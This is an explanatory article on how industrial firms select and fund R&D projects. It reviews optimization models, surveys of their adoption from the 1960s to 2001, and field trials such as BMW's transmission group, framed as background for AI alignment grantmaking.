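# How industrial firms manage research and development portfolios, and what their record means for AI alignment grantmaking

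## What choice does a firm face when it manages a research portfolio?

Research and development (R&D) portfolio management is the repeated process by which a firm chooses, ranks, funds and stops projects across its whole set of development projects. A chemical company might have a hundred candidate projects, from a new coating to a cheaper way of making an old one, but only enough money and chemists for thirty. It has to pick thirty, then pick again a few months later, when some have gone badly and new proposals have come in. Since the 1960s, management scientists have offered firms mathematical models to help them choose. Philanthropies that fund AI alignment research, which aims to make AI systems that are safe and reliably act as intended, also divide limited money among uncertain projects, so industry's experience with these models may interest them.

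Cooper, Edgett and Kleinschmidt (1997), in *Portfolio Management in New Product Development*, stress that a firm constantly revises its list of active projects. It evaluates new proposals, speeds up or kills existing projects, and moves people and money among them. The firm has to judge the list as a whole, because projects that are each sensible on their own can still make a bad portfolio, for instance if twelve good projects all need the same three engineers.

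### Four goals

When Cooper and colleagues interviewed managers at leading firms, they found three goals behind the various methods in use. Cooper and Edgett, in *Portfolio Management*, a later handbook chapter, add a fourth (the last one here):

- Value: the largest total worth, measured by long-term profit or whatever else the firm cares about.
- Balance: a reasonable mix of long and short projects, risky and safe ones, across markets and technologies.
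- Fit with strategy: spending that matches what the firm says it is trying to do.
- A number of projects that the firm's people and money can carry. With too many, projects queue for staff, reach the market late, and skip early homework. Cooper and Edgett warn that firms which compare the working days their projects need with the days their staff have often find two or three times too many projects.

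These goals conflict. The portfolio with the highest forecast profit may consist mostly of quick, safe improvements to existing products, and in that case a firm that wants to enter a new field has to give up some of that profit. The managers Cooper and colleagues interviewed did not say outright which goal came first, so the researchers inferred it from the tools the managers had picked. A chart of the project mix is good for seeing balance, while a ranked list is good for pursuing value.

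### What one project is worth

A dollar that arrives in two years is worth less than a dollar today, because the firm could invest today's dollar in the meantime. To correct for this, the firm discounts future payments. At a rate of 10 percent a year, it divides a payment due in one year by 1.1 and a payment due in two years by 1.1 × 1.1 = 1.21. Net present value (NPV) is the sum of a project's discounted cash flows, with costs counted as negative. One project in McGraw Hill's *Capital Rationing Models*, a textbook supplement, costs $5 million now and returns $5 million after a year and $20 million after two. Its NPV is −5 + 5/1.1 + 20/1.21, or about $16 million. Some formulas start instead from the present value of the income alone, and confusing this with NPV leads to subtracting the cost twice or not at all.

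The $16 million also depends on technical and commercial success. The laboratory may fail to make the product (technical risk), or the product may not sell (commercial risk). If managers put the chance of technical success at 0.5, and the chance of commercial success once the product exists at 0.6, the chance of both is 0.3. *Decision-Making in Technologically Based Organizations* (Clarke, 1974), a review for the Canadian government, gives an index that multiplies the two probabilities by the present value of future earnings, then divides by the present value of the R&D costs. Firms usually learn about the commercial risk later than the technical risk. *Project Portfolio Selection Techniques* (Archer and Ghasemzadeh, 1996) notes that they can rarely assess the commercial risk until the project is complete, though a firm doing development under contract has almost none of it.

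Firms seldom have to commit all of a project's money at once, and this changes what the project is worth. Suppose a feasibility study costs 2, development costs another 8, and a working product brings in 20, with a 50% chance that the technology works. Ignoring discounting, a firm that commits the full 10 at the start expects to gain 0.5 × 20 − 10 = 0. If the study reveals whether the technology works, the firm can wait for the result and spend the other 8 only if it does. It then expects to gain −2 + 0.5 × (20 − 8) = 4. The review after the study is called a gate, where managers decide whether to continue, hold or stop one project before its next stage.

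A portfolio review, by contrast, covers all the projects together. Cooper and Edgett describe two ways of combining reviews with gates. Larger firms with long, science-based projects make most of their decisions at the gates. Managers judge whether a project passes on its own merits, then rank it against the other active and waiting projects. If they approve it, they fund it at the same meeting. They also review the whole portfolio once or twice a year as a check. For firms in fast markets, such as software, Cooper and Edgett suggest making every project compete for funding at a review about four times a year, and using gates mainly to confirm that the work is on schedule and the business case still holds.

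Managers at a gate consider only one project, so they can't easily tell which other project should give up money for it. At a quarterly review they can compare all the projects, but they don't examine any of them closely, a project's team may not be there to defend it, and the meeting can take several days of senior managers' time.

### Why it looked like an optimization problem

This was a familiar kind of problem to a management scientist in the 1960s. *Planning and Budgeting in a Multiphase R&D Process* (Brandenburg and Stedry, 1966) compared it to capital budgeting, the choice of which machines and plants to buy. In both cases, a firm spends from a limited budget now for returns later. The items it chooses among depend on one another, and it can't buy half a machine or develop half a product. Economists already had mathematical programs for capital budgeting, so it seemed reasonable to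 adapt one for R&D.

In its simplest form the program gives each project j a cost cⱼ, a value vⱼ and a variable xⱼ that equals 1 if the firm funds the project and 0 if it does not. With a budget B, the task is to

maximize v₁x₁ + v₂x₂ + … + vₙxₙ

subject to c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + cₙxₙ ≤ B, with every xⱼ equal to 0 or 1.

This is an optimization model, a mathematical program that chooses which projects to fund, or how much to spend on each, to maximize a stated objective within stated limits. An example with three projects and a budget of 10 shows how its choices can differ from those of a ranked list. In the example, "worth" means a project's discounted income before subtracting its cost.

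| Project | Cost | Worth | Worth per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 1.8 |
| C | 5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |

A manager who ranks projects by worth per unit of cost funds A first. That leaves 4 of the budget, which is too little for B or C, so the portfolio is A alone, worth 12. The best portfolio is B and C, which together use the whole budget and are worth 17.5. B and C are still better after subtracting costs, at 7.5 against 6 for A.

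The ranked list can miss the best set only because the firm must fund each project in full or not at all. If the firm could buy four-fifths of B with the leftover 4, the ranked list would yield 12 + 7.2 = 19.2, the best possible result. *Balancing and optimizing a portfolio of R&D projects* notes that allowing partial funding turns the problem into a linear program, which is much easier to solve. The ranked list can therefore never fall short of the best set by more than the leftover money would have earned in the first project that did not fit, which is 7.2 here. That is not much for a firm with many projects, each small relative to the budget. Cooper and Edgett report, without giving figures, that the ranking rule did very well in simulations with random sets of projects, which is roughly what one would expect.

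A slightly larger budget can also remove the problem. With 11 to spend, the ranked list funds A and B for a total of 21, and no other set does better. Brandenburg and Stedry thought that firms would probably deal with fractional projects by stretching the budget a little, since the computer methods of 1966 could not solve large all-or-nothing problems except in special cases. They also thought the model could be useful in arguments about the budget itself. A firm can solve it with and without the limit, and the difference is the profit it forgoes by having the limit. In the example, the eleventh unit of money adds 3.5 to the total.

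The same three projects show how much value a firm can lose when its goals conflict. Suppose A would take the firm into a new market, while B and C would both update an old product. A firm that considered only value would fund B and C. If its strategy requires entering the new market, it funds A instead and gives up 5.5 in value.

Ranking does worse when projects affect one another, because it scores each project separately. In the McGraw Hill example, the firm can invest only $10 million in each of two years. Ranking by NPV per dollar puts two $5 million projects at the top, with a joint NPV of $28 million. But a $10 million project further down the list returns $30 million after one year, and that cash plus the second year's allowance covers a $40 million project that the firm could not otherwise afford. Together, the $10 million and $40 million projects have an NPV of $34 million.

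Brandenburg and Stedry were mostly interested in another dependency, between research projects and the development projects that need their results. They wrote it as an inequality, x(development) ≤ x(research), so that the program cannot pick a development project without the research project it needs. One research project may support several development projects, or a development project may need any one of several research projects, or all of them, and each case has its own inequality. With many such links, a committee would struggle to check the combinations by hand. Archer and Ghasemzadeh point out that 100 candidates allow 2¹⁰⁰ possible portfolios, roughly a 1 followed by thirty zeros.

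The objective was also a choice. *Computational Experience with Variants of the Balas Algorithm* maximized a firm's expected contract volume from its projects, within cost budgets over several periods. Rao (1969) divided a budget among technical approaches to maximize the chance that at least one would succeed. Brandenburg and Stedry thought much of the benefit came from having to write down an objective, because a laboratory that spends "in the best interests of the company" without saying what that means has no usable rule.

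Their own model treated all the estimates as certain. They defended this by saying that a model with imperfect data often does far better than no model, and only slightly worse than one with perfect data. That may be right, but they cited earlier work for it and analysed a hypothetical R&D process. Thirty years later, Archer and Ghasemzadeh saw little sign that firms used such models widely.

### Two projects that fail together

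Adding up expected values leaves out how much the total might vary. Take two projects that each pay 10 with probability one half and nothing otherwise. The expected total is 10 whether or not the projects have anything to do with each other. The spread is another matter:

- If they are independent, the total is 0 with probability one quarter, 10 with probability one half, and 20 with probability one quarter. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected value, is ¼ × 100 + ½ × 0 + ¼ × 100 = 50.
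- If they succeed or fail together, perhaps because both rest on the same unproven catalyst, the total is 0 or 20 with equal odds. The variance is ½ × 100 + ½ × 100 = 100.

Mean-variance optimization weighs a portfolio's expected value against its variance, taking into account the correlations between projects. One version maximizes expected value minus λ times variance, where λ measures how much the firm dislikes risk. With λ = 0.05, the independent pair scores 10 − 2.5 = 7.5 and the linked pair scores 10 − 5 = 5. With λ = 0, both score 10. *Capital Budgeting of Interrelated Projects*, a survey of programming methods from the 1960s, already treated uncertain outcomes as one more way in which projects are related.

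Correlation can matter even to a sponsor who doesn't mind variance. Under Rao's objective, where one success is enough, the independent pair succeeds three times in four, compared with half the time for the linked pair.

The method suits shares, which an investor can hold in almost any amount. Projects are mostly all or nothing, as Archer and Ghasemzadeh note, so the firm cannot adjust its holdings as finely. The method also needs a correlation for every pair of projects. A portfolio of 100 projects requires 4,950 correlations, and few projects will have anything like a share's price history from which to estimate them.

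### What makes real portfolios harder

In the examples, every cost, value and probability was given. Real candidate projects are at different stages. One might have a prototype and completed customer trials while another is only a page of notes, yet both need the same chemist next month. Their calculated NPVs may be identical even though one is based on data and the other on a guess.

Prospects also change while the work goes on. A rival may launch first or a test may fail, and the chosen set of projects may no longer be the best one. It is easy to solve the model again but harder to act on the new result. Cooper and Edgett remark that people and money do not move smoothly from one project to another, and Archer and Ghasemzadeh think cancellations are probably the hardest decisions to carry out, because of how they affect the people and departments involved. Some managers complained to Cooper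 and colleagues that cancelled projects tended to be revived under new names.

The firm must also choose whose values go into the model. Usually a committee decides, and its members represent departments with their own needs. They may have to consider whether to give up some profit so that every department gets at least one project. Clarke describes a study of one corporate laboratory in which researchers and technicians gave high ratings to ideas that used well-understood methods and could be finished quickly, whereas management favoured ideas that met an urgent need. The two groups agreed about many of the ideas, but where they disagreed, a single objective function would have had to favour one group's preferences over the other's.

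Finally, a model can only select from the projects on its list. *Managing innovation portfolios*, a recent overview, attributes much of firms' dissatisfaction to putting too much effort into selecting from an assumed list of reasonable candidates and too little into creating projects that serve the strategy. Brandenburg and Stedry had recognized part of this problem in 1966. In their scheme, when the optimizer rejected a proposal, the laboratory looked for other projects that could share its research costs, then ran the optimizer again on the larger package.

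## Have firms adopted optimization models?

Most firms did not adopt optimization models, at least up to about 2000. Researchers began asking whether firms used them in the early 1960s, when the models were still new, and for the next four decades they usually found few users or none. The exception is a 1974 Canadian survey, in which about one firm in six reported using optimization. Most of the samples are small or hand-picked, so they are better evidence that use was uncommon than of the exact share of firms using the models.

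### The first ten years of surveys

Baker and Pound's *R and D project selection* (1964) reviewed the methods that management scientists had proposed and analysed interviews about what laboratories did. It found "little thorough testing and only scattered use of the proposed methods", as quoted in *Research Funding as an Investment* (1986), a report by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. Baker and Pound blamed the scattered use partly on shortcomings in the models and partly on the lack of testing, which left research managers with very little evidence about whether a model would work in their own laboratories.

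In 1966 Albert Rubenstein, who studied research management at Northwestern University, also said that organizations commonly estimated a project's cost and return, but that very few used those estimates in a formal model to generate the best portfolio (quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment). He thought the use of quantitative methods had not increased appreciably since 1950.

Burton Dean published a study of 36 firms in 1968. According to Clarke, the only mathematical models Dean found in use were scoring models, in which managers rate a project on several criteria and combine the ratings. But all 34 firms that described their criteria said they used quantitative ones. Sixteen looked at annual profitability, for example, and fourteen at the annual rate of return. So these firms were willing to put numbers on projects, but they did not use a program to choose the set of projects from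 those numbers.

A task force of the Industrial Research Institute, an association of companies with research laboratories, then looked at 27 large companies and reported in 1971. It found formal selection procedures in most of them but little use of computerized selection models. It also found that practice depended heavily on the kind of project:

- For exploratory research, one person or a small group usually decided, on the strength of a page or two of qualitative information. The originator's reputation and the forcefulness of the proposal both counted.
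- For risky moves into new businesses, a corporate committee increasingly decided. It made some use of economic projections, but very little use of quantitative methods for handling uncertainty.
- For work supporting an existing business, such as making a current product more cheaply, managers had plenty of data and relied on standard economic projections.

The chemical companies in this group scrutinized projects more closely as spending grew. The person with the idea and a first-line supervisor could agree on an exploratory project and pay for it from a discretionary account, and it would have been odd to run an optimization for that. A survey that records only whether a firm uses a model can miss such differences, because the same firm may handle its cheap early projects and its expensive late ones differently.

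Clarke's review for the Canadian government (1974) gathered these surveys and a number of smaller ones, but he did not survey firms himself. He tried to list everything published since 1967 and gave most weight to empirical work. He noted at least a hundred new papers, and by then managers could choose from over a hundred models or variations. William Souder's 1969 literature review for his doctoral dissertation found that 14 of 41 published models had ever been applied to a real problem. That is a reasonable share for academic proposals, but a single application does not amount to routine use. Clarke concluded that only a few companies in the United States and England had experimented with the more sophisticated programming models. In *Methodology for increasing the adoption of R & D project selection models*, Souder, Maher and colleagues (1973) likewise thought the models were potentially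 useful but not in widespread routine use.

Some publications in this literature repeat the same evidence. The Office of Technology Assessment's 1986 chapter relies on Baker and Pound, Dean, and the 27-company task force, and Clarke had relied on the same three. Five publications that report the same conclusion may therefore rest on two or three sets of interviews. Clarke warned that some of the statements he reported came from one study of one department.

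### One Canadian firm in six

A few months after Clarke's review, Dunn and Harnden (1974), two business professors at the University of Alberta, reported different findings in *An Investigation into the Climate for Technological Innovation in Canada*. They sent a questionnaire to every firm known to be doing R&D in Canada in the autumn of 1973 and received 196 usable replies. They asked each firm whether it was using, had dropped, planned to use or had never used five kinds of selection technique. The counts below combine firms that had used a technique for different lengths of time.

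| Technique | Using it | Planning to | Never used | Dropped it | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking projects by preference | 97 | 6 | 39 | 2 | 52 |
| Scoring models | 31 | 12 | 73 | 4 | 76 |
| Economic models, such as net present value | 89 | 8 | 42 | 1 | 56 |
| Constrained optimization | 31 | 7 | 79 | 1 | 78 |
| Risk analysis by simulation | 31 | 11 | 73 | 3 | 78 |

Thirty-one firms used optimization, which is 16 percent of all the replies, or 26 percent of the firms that answered that part of the question. This is far more than the "essentially nil" use that one researcher quoted by Clarke described in 1964. Optimization was also as common in this survey as scoring models, which were much more popular elsewhere.

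There are reasons to doubt that all 31 firms were solving mathematical programs. The questionnaire described the models as ones that "attempt to optimize an economic objective function subject to specific resource constraints". A manager who ranked projects by expected return, and stopped when the money ran out, could reasonably think this described him. The question did not cover which program the firm ran or whether anyone followed its answer. Fifteen of the 31 said they had been optimizing for more than five years, so since 1968 or earlier, when large selection problems were still mostly too hard to solve. Optimization also requires several proposals to choose from, but only 84 of the 196 firms said they chose projects that way, while 136 said they looked at proposals one at a time (34 said both). Dunn and Harnden commented that models of this type were not widely used, although they were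 surprised by how many firms used selection techniques of any kind.

On the other hand, the questionnaire offered separate boxes for ranking and for economic models, so a firm that only ranked its projects had a more obvious box to tick. Computers of the day could also solve some smaller problems as linear programs. Some of the 31 were probably real users and some were not, but their answers don't show which.

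The survey also asked firms that used none of the techniques why they did not, but most left the question blank. Of the 56 that gave a reason, 16 said they lacked knowledge of the techniques and 10 said the firm was too small. Only 7 thought the techniques were unnecessary or did not work, so at least in Canada, many non-users had never actually rejected optimization.

### No users among 29 large American firms

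Interviews are a better way to find out what a manager means by "optimization". For *The Practice of Management Science in R&D Project Management*, Liberatore and Titus (1983) interviewed 40 people at 29 Fortune 500 firms. Most were in charge of R&D budgets, and the rest were senior staff. Liberatore and Titus chose the firms to get a mix of industries and regions, not at random. They asked which techniques people knew and used, how much the techniques affected decisions, and what had recently changed or was about to change.

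The firms made heavy use of financial methods to choose projects, and the managers thought these methods had a large effect. Some firms used network models, which chart the order in which a project's tasks must happen, but none used mathematical programming to allocate R&D resources. These findings are compatible because a firm can calculate the net present value of every project and still choose among them by discussing them.

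Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from the Canadian result. If 16 percent of large American firms had been using optimization, a random sample of 29 would have contained no users less than one time in a hundred. Either the American firms were different or, more likely, the interviewers counted fewer things as optimization. Some large American firms could still have been using these models, even though none of the 29 were. If one firm in ten used them, a random sample of 29 would include no users about one time in twenty.

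The economist Edwin Mansfield, who had studied industrial R&D for years, had a similar impression in 1982. He wrote that most companies found economic evaluation of projects worthwhile but had not made extensive use of the more sophisticated models. Some laboratories took their quantitative methods very seriously, while others used them for little more than justifying decisions based on hunches and office politics. The Office of Technology Assessment, which cites Mansfield, reviewed the surveys and interviewed several research managers. It thought the evidence suggested limited practical use, but warned that the surveys were few, covered limited numbers of firms and were not necessarily representative.

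### Thirty-five firms chosen because they were good at it

The strongest statement that firms do not use optimization models came from Cooper and colleagues in 1997. They gathered information from 35 leading firms in various industries and studied five in detail, asking which methods they used, why, and what problems they had. These five included the American arm of the chemical company Hoechst, the minerals company English China Clay, the Royal Bank of Canada, and the consumer goods company Reckitt & Colman. The other 30, most of them North American, supplied data on their methods, experiences and results.

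Cooper and colleagues found no evidence that the firms used mathematical programming or were interested in it. Every firm had rejected the idea of a "black box" that would take in data and return a prioritized list of projects. The firms preferred tools that helped managers decide. Their systems were otherwise quite different, even though many of their managers had read the same books and hired the same consultants.

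Cooper and colleagues chose these firms for their experience and proficiency in portfolio management and for how much they could teach about it. The result is therefore better evidence about the best firms than about average ones. Companies that had spent heavily on portfolio methods were the most likely to use optimization, and several of these firms had made expensive attempts to build portfolio models. So the Canadian explanation, that managers had never heard of the techniques, does not fit them well. But a hand-picked sample can't be used to estimate how many average firms had no portfolio method, or how many had bought an optimizer on a consultant's advice. Average firms probably didn't use optimization more than the leaders did, but the study did not measure this.

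The researchers also decided which firms counted as proficient. Of the four firms named above that they studied in depth, three (Hoechst, the Royal Bank and Reckitt & Colman) also appear in the paper's list of companies for which Robert Cooper had consulted. Cooper was best known for promoting a stage-and-gate system, and all the firms in the study used some process of that kind. Consulting clients are a natural source of companies willing to talk in detail, but a company where a group of mathematicians quietly ran an optimizer was perhaps less likely to come to Cooper's attention, or to strike him as a model of good practice. The finding therefore holds for firms that were good at managing portfolios in roughly the way he recommended.

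### Models that inform an argument

As the surveys accumulated, some model builders changed their aim. Schmidt and Freeland (1992), in *Recent progress in modeling R&D project-selection processes*, date the change to the 1970s. The optimization models had ignored the organizations in which people make decisions. In the newer work, model builders studied how managers reach decisions and tried to give them insight rather than an answer.

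For the three projects in the previous section, a program built to decide would select B and C for funding. A program built to inform might show what the firm would give up by funding A instead, and what it would gain from a slightly larger budget. Both programs use the same arithmetic, but the second gives managers something to discuss, and they can consider factors missing from the model.

Rubenstein complained that the models treated selection as a single event instead of a continuing process and left no room for experience and intuition. Baker and Pound pointed to the shortage of data, to R&D people who distrusted operations research and knew little about it, and to organizations too unstable to keep a formal method going. A better algorithm would not have fixed most of these problems. Souder and colleagues proposed measuring R&D managers' attitudes towards adoption first, then designing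 the models around them. *Factors Affecting Adoption of a Quantitative Method for R&D Project Selection* describes a trial in one R&D organization that gives this approach some support, because people's willingness to adopt the model depended strongly on how valuable they thought its data were.

It isn't clear how much of a change this was for managers. Clarke wrote in 1974 that none of the authors he had read claimed the purpose of a formal model was to make the decision. Of the 196 Canadian firms Dunn and Harnden surveyed, 155 agreed that the main purpose of formal decision processes was to help managers decide, and only 13 agreed that it was to decide for them. Managers seem to have wanted an aid all along. But an optimization model's main output is a chosen set of projects, whatever its authors say it is for, and researchers took some time to start building other tools.

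*Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* (2001) reports that a research group at the carmaker kept using a mathematical programming model because it made project selection more transparent, but did not use it for constrained optimization, its intended purpose. A survey could fairly count that group as either a user or a non-user. The case also shows that Cooper and colleagues' finding of no interest did not extend to every large firm.

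### Possible exceptions, and the years since 2001

In these studies, optimization does not appear to have been normal in any industry. The most likely exceptions are the British gas and electricity authorities, where researchers reported that a linear programming model had apparently been introduced successfully, though Clarke could not tell whether anyone kept using it routinely. Several pharmaceutical companies had experimented with quantitative approaches by the early 1970s, mostly with questionable benefit. In the Canadian survey, the use of optimization varied by industry more than chance would explain, and Dunn and Harnden judged manufacturers to be less advanced in quantitative selection than other technology-based firms, so some groups of firms outside manufacturing may have used it. The type of project seems to have made more difference than the sector. Firms calculated most when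 the work was close to an existing product and the costs and benefits were fairly well known.

The BMW article is the most recent of these studies, and it is 25 years old. None of them can show whether firms in 2026 still avoid optimization, or how many now have it through portfolio software or AI tools. Ordinary computers now solve many selection problems that were out of reach in 1966, but this may not have increased adoption much. By 1997 managers were objecting that the models were black boxes, and faster computers don't make them easier to understand. Software also makes adoption harder to measure. A firm can buy a portfolio package to track its projects and never run its optimizer, or use an AI tool to summarize proposals while a committee chooses among them. A new survey would have to ask whether firms ever change which projects they fund because of the program's results.

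## What happened when optimization models were tried on real projects?

In the documented trials, organizations mostly kept the parts of the models that helped them describe and compare projects, but made little lasting use of the part that chose among them. The models' portfolios sometimes scored better on the researchers' measures than the ones managers had chosen, but this did little to persuade managers. No trial funded one set of projects picked by an optimizer and a similar set picked by managers, then compared the results.

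### Replaying past decisions

A cheap way to test a model is to give it an old decision and see whether it would have chosen well. Souder (1973), in *Analytical Effectiveness of Mathematical Models for R&D Project Selection*, did this with thirty actual R&D projects. He built four programming models along the lines of published ones, collected the planning data for the projects, and had each model choose which to fund and how much to spend on them. He then compared the results with three other allocations:

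- a pro rata split, which shares out the money by a fixed rule without judging the projects
- the allocation management had actually made
- the best allocation in hindsight, given which projects had succeeded and which had failed

Souder concluded that the models "may be effective decision aids" if managers use them at the right stage of a project's life, but he did not conclude that they outperformed management. He thought the choice of model should depend on the manager's objectives and on how the manager saw the selection problem.

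The benchmarks measure how much of the possible improvement over the pro rata split each method achieved. Suppose, with invented figures, that the pro rata split would have earned 40, management earned 55, a model would have earned 70, and the best allocation in hindsight would have earned 100. The model would then have achieved half of the possible improvement, and management a quarter. Nobody should expect to reach 100, because even a manager who knows that each of ten projects has an even chance of success can't tell which ones will work.

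Luck also affects the comparison between a model and management. Suppose the model's chosen project has a 60% chance of success, and the manager's, of equal cost and value, has a 40% chance. If the projects are independent, the model's choice looks better 36% of the time, the manager's looks better 16% of the time, and they tie the remaining 48%. Comparing choices across thirty projects averages out some of this luck, but not much if one or two big successes supply most of the value. Testing four models also raises the chance that at least one beats management by luck.

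A more serious problem is that management's decisions affected the outcomes. A project may have failed because management underfunded it, and it would then wrongly look like a bad project in hindsight. Clarke noted that forecasts of technical success can be self-fulfilling, because people make an extra effort when they expect success and may let a project fail when they don't. This biases a hindsight test towards whatever management funded.

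Even if a model clearly outperformed managers, that would not show that optimization was the reason. The model uses consistent data on every project, which managers may not have had when they decided. To isolate the effect of optimization, a researcher would also need to compare the model with a simple ranking of the projects based on the same data. A pro rata split can't serve this purpose because it ignores the data.

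### Better portfolios that managers did not want

Later the same year, *Utility and Perceived Acceptability of R&D Project Selection Models* (Souder, 1973) tested three models in five organizations that did development work. All three maximized expected value. Souder compared the portfolio each model prescribed with the one managers had implemented, measuring value by profit, return on investment, spending on unsuccessful efforts and money left unspent. He also asked whether the managers were willing to adopt the models.

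One of the three models did well at finding valuable portfolios in all five organizations, but it was acceptable in only two. Managers generally gave this ability little weight when deciding whether to adopt a model. Souder judged the models "largely irrelevant and managerially unacceptable" for the projects and selection processes he had studied, a much harsher verdict than he had reached a few months earlier.

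The managers may have had good reasons for rejecting the models. Souder's measures can conflict with one another: a project that turns 1 into 3 has a better return on investment than one that turns 10 into 15, but a smaller profit (2 instead of 5). Penalizing money spent on failures favours safe projects, and a firm trying to enter a new field has to accept some failures. A manager who cared about something Souder did not measure could sensibly reject a portfolio that scored higher. But some managers may have rejected a good model because it was unfamiliar or threatened their influence.

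*Final Report on a Series of Studies on the Design Requirements* (1970), by Albert Rubenstein's research group at Northwestern University, gives a little evidence on this from another firm, a large manufacturer where managers' decisions often differed from the results of an economic analysis. How much managers thought a project would contribute to the firm in the long run, how high a priority they gave it, and how urgent they thought it was all helped to predict the differences. The money already spent on the project and the apparent interest of top managers did not help to explain them. This counts slightly against the idea that managers overrule the analysis for political reasons. But the data were managers' own perceptions, and it is easier for managers to tell a researcher that a project is urgent than to admit that they favored it because their boss did.

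Managers who aren't persuaded by a model's value might still accept one designed around their attitudes. Souder and colleagues reported three cases in which managers' attitudes to such models went from negative to positive and their organizations adopted the models for long-term use. This is the best evidence from the period that managers could come to accept formal models, but the researchers were reporting on their own method, and adopting a model does not prove that it improves the portfolio.

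Firms also do not always keep using the models they adopt. Clarke describes a planning system that Souder introduced in the organic research department of Monsanto, a chemical company. It used dynamic programming, a technique for optimizing a sequence of decisions, to select projects, set their budgets and schedule them. A year after Souder installed the system, the department stopped using the part that selected projects.

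### A risk model in a working laboratory

Rubenstein's group also tried a model on live decisions at a large manufacturer of equipment for other businesses. For about three months, an investigator interviewed the firm's director of exploratory research once or twice a week by telephone and once a month in person to learn how he judged projects. The group turned his criteria into a form on which staff entered possible outcomes and the probability of each. A computer then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, repeatedly drawing an outcome for each uncertain quantity according to the stated probabilities and calculating the project's payoff. The program produced a range of payoffs for each project, with an indication of how likely they were, but did not choose a portfolio.

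The director first tried it on 31 projects that the firm had already accepted for funding in 1969. He called meetings in which the four to eight people responsible for a project supplied the estimates together. Nearly all of them welcomed the chance to state how uncertain they were, although many found it extremely difficult to turn their intuitions into numbers. After seeing the analysis, the proposers of two projects recommended dropping them, and the firm did. The staff of a third project seriously revised their research strategy.

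These are real changes to a portfolio, which is more than was documented in most of the other trials. People made them by examining their own projects more carefully, without an optimizer. It is harder to know whether the changes were improvements, because nobody can observe what the two dropped projects would have achieved.

The firm then made the procedure part of its selection process for exploratory research. Sixty-nine people took part in 105 evaluations, and each evaluation took one and a half to two hours of each participant's time. If these meetings were as large as the earlier ones, the evaluations took about 600 to 1,700 hours of staff time in total.

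Northwestern University researchers interviewed 64 of the 69 participants. The procedure had made the participants want more information, but 27 said they had no adequate way of getting it. Some found that the data did not exist, and others that the people who had the data did not want to share them. According to Clarke, participants who doubted that the firm should routinely use such a model said it was too complex, had design limitations, or needed extra data that were not worth collecting.

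*Factors Affecting Adoption of a Quantitative Method for R&D Project Selection*, which Michael Maher and Rubenstein published in 1974, apparently describes the same experiment. Changes in how the organization worked and the strategy for introducing the method seemed to matter less for adoption than many management theorists had supposed, and people's opinion of the data mattered more.

This trial involved a single firm that was willing to take part. At another industrial laboratory, the same group spent a long time developing its methods, but the managers withdrew before the experiment began. The published trials therefore probably come from unusually receptive organizations.

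### BMW keeps the table and drops the optimizer

The most detailed account of an optimization model in use is *Selecting R&D Projects at BMW*, by Christoph Loch, Michael Pich, Christian Terwiesch and Michael Urbschat. They worked with a group that made transmission technology ready for BMW's vehicle developers to use. In the late 1990s the group had to develop the "best powertrain 2000". It had 80 project ideas, ten for new technologies and the rest for improvements to existing parts.

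Until then, the engineers had mostly decided among themselves what to work on. Management committees later judged the resulting concepts by criteria the engineers often did not expect. For example, a concept that saved fuel might be rejected because someone who drove the prototype found it noisy. Vehicle projects adopted fewer than half of the group's new technologies. The group then got a new manager from outside transmission engineering, who could not rely on experience as his predecessor had. He let engineers spend 20% of the group's resources on their own initiatives but required an objective justification for the other 80%.

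The manager and his engineers first made a table of projects and criteria, with pluses and minuses for good and bad effects. The table could show that one project was better than another on every criterion, but it couldn't show how to choose between a project that saved fuel and one that made the car more comfortable. The manager already knew one of the academics, and they began to treat the problem as one of closing gaps between current and target performance.

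This required many estimates. The group divided eight general criteria, such as comfort and cost, into 41 specific ones. On each, a score of 0 meant the level of BMW's worst direct competitor and 100 meant the target. The engineers estimated how far current transmissions fell short of the targets, how much each project would help or hurt, and how many person-years each project would take. Rating the effects of 80 projects on 41 criteria could have taken 3,280 estimates, but a typical project affected only four or five criteria, so the group needed perhaps 400.

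The academics then wrote a mathematical program. Leaving out its allowance for different types of transmission, it was to

minimize w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₄₁s₄₁

where wⱼ is the importance of criterion j and sⱼ is the shortfall that remains after the chosen projects have made their contributions. A shortfall cannot go below zero, so there is no credit for exceeding a target. The chosen projects also had to fit within three years of the group's staff time, and about ten further constraints ruled out combinations that could not go into the same transmission.

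Exceeding a target adds no value, so a project's value depends on which others the group funds. Suppose fuel economy is 30 points short. Project P would close the whole gap and takes four person-years, while Q would close 20 points and takes two. Project R would close 15 points of a different, equally important gap, and also takes two. With two person-years available, the best choice is Q. With four, it is Q and R, which close 35 points in total. With six, it is P and R, which close 45, and Q drops out because P alone closes the fuel economy gap. No fixed ranking of the three projects gives the best choice at all three staffing levels. Loch and colleagues discussed this effect with the engineers when demonstrating the model.

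The group kept the criteria, the estimates and the comparison of gaps, and its manager required engineers to present every new idea in these terms. The group first used this approach to choose between improving BMW's four-speed automatic and developing a continuously variable transmission, which has no fixed gears. A chart showed senior managers where the new transmission would help and where it would leave problems, including noise, space and manufacturing cost. The managers immediately approved the group's proposal. The decision did not involve the limit on staff time or the conflicts between projects, which were the reasons for having an optimizer.

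After that, the group looked for the projects that reduced the weighted shortfall most, but did not optimize the whole set. The manager avoided the word "optimization" outside his own group. Inside it, the engineers had several difficulties with the program:

- Their estimates were round numbers, so many portfolios had nearly the same score. A small change in one estimate could produce a very different recommended list.
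- When several portfolios tied for best, the program stopped at different ones depending on where it had started, and some made less sense to the engineers than others.
- They could not follow what the program was doing even with three projects and three criteria.
- Changes to the model often required help from the academics, who had also built a simulation to deal with uncertainty that the group had no time to learn.

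Some engineers also feared having to pursue a project they disliked because it had the biggest number.

The near-ties between portfolios reduced how much the optimizer could add. If twenty portfolios score almost as well as the best one, the group loses little by choosing whichever of them it prefers. But the group still has to find one, and it might miss them all if it compares projects one at a time and several fill the same gap.

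A 1999 draft of *Selecting R&D Projects at BMW* gave two explanations for what happened. First, the model left out things that mattered, such as risk and strategic fit, so optimizing promised little extra benefit for a lot of extra work. Second, a mathematical method is like any other technology that moves from a university to a company. The formulas are easy to hand over, but people learn to adapt them and interpret the results only by solving problems together. BMW and the academics had each set aside limited time for this and stopped when it ran out. The version published in 2001 presented the second explanation as an alternative to the first.

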